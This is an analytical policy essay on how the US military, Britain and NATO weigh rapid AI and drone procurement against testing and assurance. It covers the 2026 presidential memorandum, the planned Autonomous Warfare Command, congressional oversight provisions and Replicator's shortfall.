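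Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages that no board can fix by waiving requirements. The Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, and a new one can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting a government computing facility takes six to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex. Contracts often don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, cutting tests further would do little to make the demonstrations happen sooner.

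### The presidential memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, draws on both views. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and provide the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, they must test AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable and controllable.

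The memorandum's public text gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but that figure comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the public text.

Trump set the same 120-day deadline, 3 October, for standard methods for testing AI, which he assigned to the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Both would meet real needs, but as Kane and Chaudhry point out, nobody received the job of carrying out the assurance, or any money for it. They see only two candidates in the Pentagon, DOT&E and the Responsible AI Office. The office began to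 improve its testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Under one of those policies, no company may be able to block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for test arrangements. The policy serves assurance as well as speed, since a model its supplier can change without notice is hard to test and risky to rely on.

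### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the lesson of Ukraine was that a force needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The command would "fuse procurement with operations", so that soldiers and engineers could revise equipment together.

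The plan addresses some of the problems that made earlier purchases disappointing. A command that both buys and uses drones should learn sooner about failures such as the Army's pairing of Shadow drones with Apaches. But it would also evaluate its own purchases, and its leaders might be slow to admit that one had failed.

The command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets these dates:

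- By 4 December 2026, the project's leaders direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, they confer with Congress about the command's legal powers.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon sends Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command begins operating.

A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. Without it, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and adapting them, and does not mention testing.

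In a second memo, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue. Recording the risks of delay is a good idea, because officials rarely investigate the harm it causes. But unless they also record the risks of acting, such as a jammer interfering with airliners, officials can most easily avoid a bad report by approving every request.

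### What Congress ordered

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. In the next budget, the Pentagon asked for two-thirds less money for DOT&E. The act also authorised a "sandbox" where staff can try out AI safely, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate AI models, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

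In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to bring testing policy closer to leading companies' practices. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of them by August. Since 2025, assurance in the United States has therefore existed more in policy than in practice, so the lack of results is only weak evidence against it.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the following year's act. As Liang describes it, the draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. People would have to be able to supervise an AI weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of how it selected its targets.

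The draft also calls for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its most useful provisions, because the Navy's database contained no report mentioning the USS McCain's steering system until after the fatal collision. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

People who worry about delay have good reason to object to the rule on manual control. Nobody can take control of a drone that attacks after jamming cuts its radio link, and jamming is the main reason for wanting such a drone. Senior officials can approve it under the present directive if it stays within the time and area its commander set, but they could not under a strict reading of the draft. The rule's effect depends largely on whether a fail-safe that makes the drone abandon its attack would satisfy it.

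The draft would require DOT&E to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but that would be hard to do with a budget cut by two-thirds.

The bill does not seem to have become law by the end of November. It would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November still allowed for Congress not passing a law to create one. The House and Senate could still drop or weaken the AI provisions when they agree on a final text. The provisions' chances looked reasonable in June, because the committee's Republican majority accepted language that two senior Democrats had drafted.

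### British and NATO rules

Britain and NATO have made assurance part of their general AI policy. In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It covers systems from planning to use and makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry.

In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for responsible use of AI. Under the reliability principle, an AI system must have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. Under the governability principle, people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance.

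These commitments have not stopped NATO or Britain from trying to buy quickly. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a goal of signing contracts for commercial technology within three months. A buyer with formal rules on responsible AI can still move fast, at least when another military has already used the product, but the rules may have had little influence on the NATO purchase. A stricter check would be whether NATO or Britain has delayed or rejected an AI system because it failed a test.

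### Why Replicator delivered hundreds of drones

Replicator, the best-known American attempt to buy drones quickly in large numbers, had delivered hundreds by August 2025 instead of the promised thousands.

Testing explains little of the shortfall. Steckler notes that the programme fielded its Switchblades relatively quickly by Pentagon standards. There is no sign that less testing would have produced thousands of drones, though more testing against jamming might have led the Pentagon to buy something else.

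Contracting probably explains more. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, chose not to give Replicator its own budget, to avoid "new bureaucracy". The services provided the money instead and insisted on using their existing contracts. Different offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Hicks had wanted to save time, but her decision left the programme dependent on the procedures it was meant to bypass.

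The choice of drone also affected how many the Pentagon could buy. For $100 million it could get about 1,000 of the Switchblades that the services' committee chose, or more than 100,000 drones at the price of most attritable drones in Ukraine, which is under $1,000. The weapons are not equivalent, but a price difference of that size matters for a programme whose goal is large numbers.

But American industry could not have supplied drones at Ukrainian prices. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer who says building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", and attributes this to the government's limits on Chinese parts in weapons. American factory workers also earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. The limits on Chinese parts are the closest thing to a safety constraint in this history, since they protect against sabotage and the loss of supplies in a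 war with China. Because they make drones so much more expensive, relaxing them would probably have helped Replicator more than cutting tests.

Doctrine had little effect on how many drones Replicator delivered. But units received no guidance on how to fight with them, so many might have stayed in storage even if Replicator had met its target.

This account relies heavily on interviews with two officials who worked on the programme, and they may find it easier to blame procedures than their own decisions. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each problem reduced the number of drones. But the comparison with LUCAS supports their account. That drone reached combat within a year of its contract, under the same testing laws, when the Pentagon paid a small firm through a fund created for quick purchases.

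The Pentagon has since changed how it buys drones more than how it tests them. It has replaced the officials who each ran a group of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", who control everything in their field, so the same office should now manage a drone and its warhead. It has also abolished its slow procedure for agreeing on requirements. Steckler welcomes much of this but warns that, without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build. Putting one office in charge also doesn't guarantee speed. The F-35 fighter has had a joint programme office since 2001 and still fell more than ten years behind schedule.

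The Pentagon has also started using tests to choose drones. In the first phase of its Drone Dominance competition, which has more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, it scored drones on set tasks and on criteria such as ease of use and speed of production. A Ukrainian company, SkyFall, won with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entrant. The competition measured the drones' performance directly, whereas Replicator had relied on a committee's judgment. Such testing speeds up procurement because buyers learn early which products to drop.

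### Testing in proportion to harm

Steckler and others hold a view between these two, that testing should continue, but with modernised methods and in proportion to the consequences of failure. The potential savings are larger than the small cost of operational testing suggests. According to a RAND study that Steckler cites, all testing and evaluation accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons.

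Since even a cheap drone can do serious harm if it chooses its own targets, a ministry could set the amount of testing by the harm a failure would do instead of by price, for example:

| System | Likely result of a failure | Suitable testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that drafts supply plans | Wasted staff time | A short trial, then monitoring |
| Cheap drone with a pilot | A lost drone | A few days of trials, some under jamming |
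| Cheap drone that picks its own targets | Dead soldiers or civilians | Many trials in varied conditions, with outside review |
| Targeting software for the whole force | The same mistake in every unit | Comparison with analysts, repeated for each new version |

Modernising mostly means buying equipment and hiring people. Steckler wants staff whose job is to attack AI systems as an enemy would, better simulators and test ranges, and ranges where units can crash drones while they learn. He also wants anonymous channels for soldiers to report equipment that doesn't work. Schmidt and Guertin add that AI could coordinate tests across many laboratories at once, provided people still make the final judgment.

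Kane and Chaudhry would use Hegseth's methods to build this capacity. They propose making workforce, computing, data and evaluation a pace-setting project, with one leader, a budget and direct access to the Barrier Removal Board. If the Pentagon has not moved enough money to the project within two years, they say it should ask Congress for more.

People who put speed first can object that two years is a long time to wait for better tests when models change every few months. They can also point to Iraq, where soldiers and marines urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The vehicles took years to arrive, and Steckler writes that hundreds of people died because of the delay. Proportionate testing also requires someone to categorize each system, which adds another review, and reviews tend to grow, as Kendall said DOT&E's had.

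These are good reasons to keep the categories few and to put a time limit on the decision, but weaker reasons to drop testing for the systems that could do the most harm. Steckler also gives examples of haste, including the B-29 bomber, which went into production during the Second World War before its testing was complete. More B-29s were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

People who put assurance first object that "proportionate" can easily become an excuse. Software can also move from one category to another without anyone changing its code. A chatbot approved for supply plans belongs in the first row of the table, but it moves to a different row if an officer uses it to rank targets. The Pentagon would have to approve software for a particular use and block other uses, or at least monitor for them.

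They also worry that services will choose whichever category requires the least testing. DOT&E staff told GAO that this could happen with the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and urgent purchases. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Some of the others may not need its oversight, and GAO did not report that any service had used the route to avoid a test.

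GAO suggested that Congress consider writing these programmes into DOT&E's legal mandate. Adding the other 95 or so would bring DOT&E's list back to about 268, roughly what it was before the cut. DOT&E would have to oversee them all with about a third of the civilian posts it had then.
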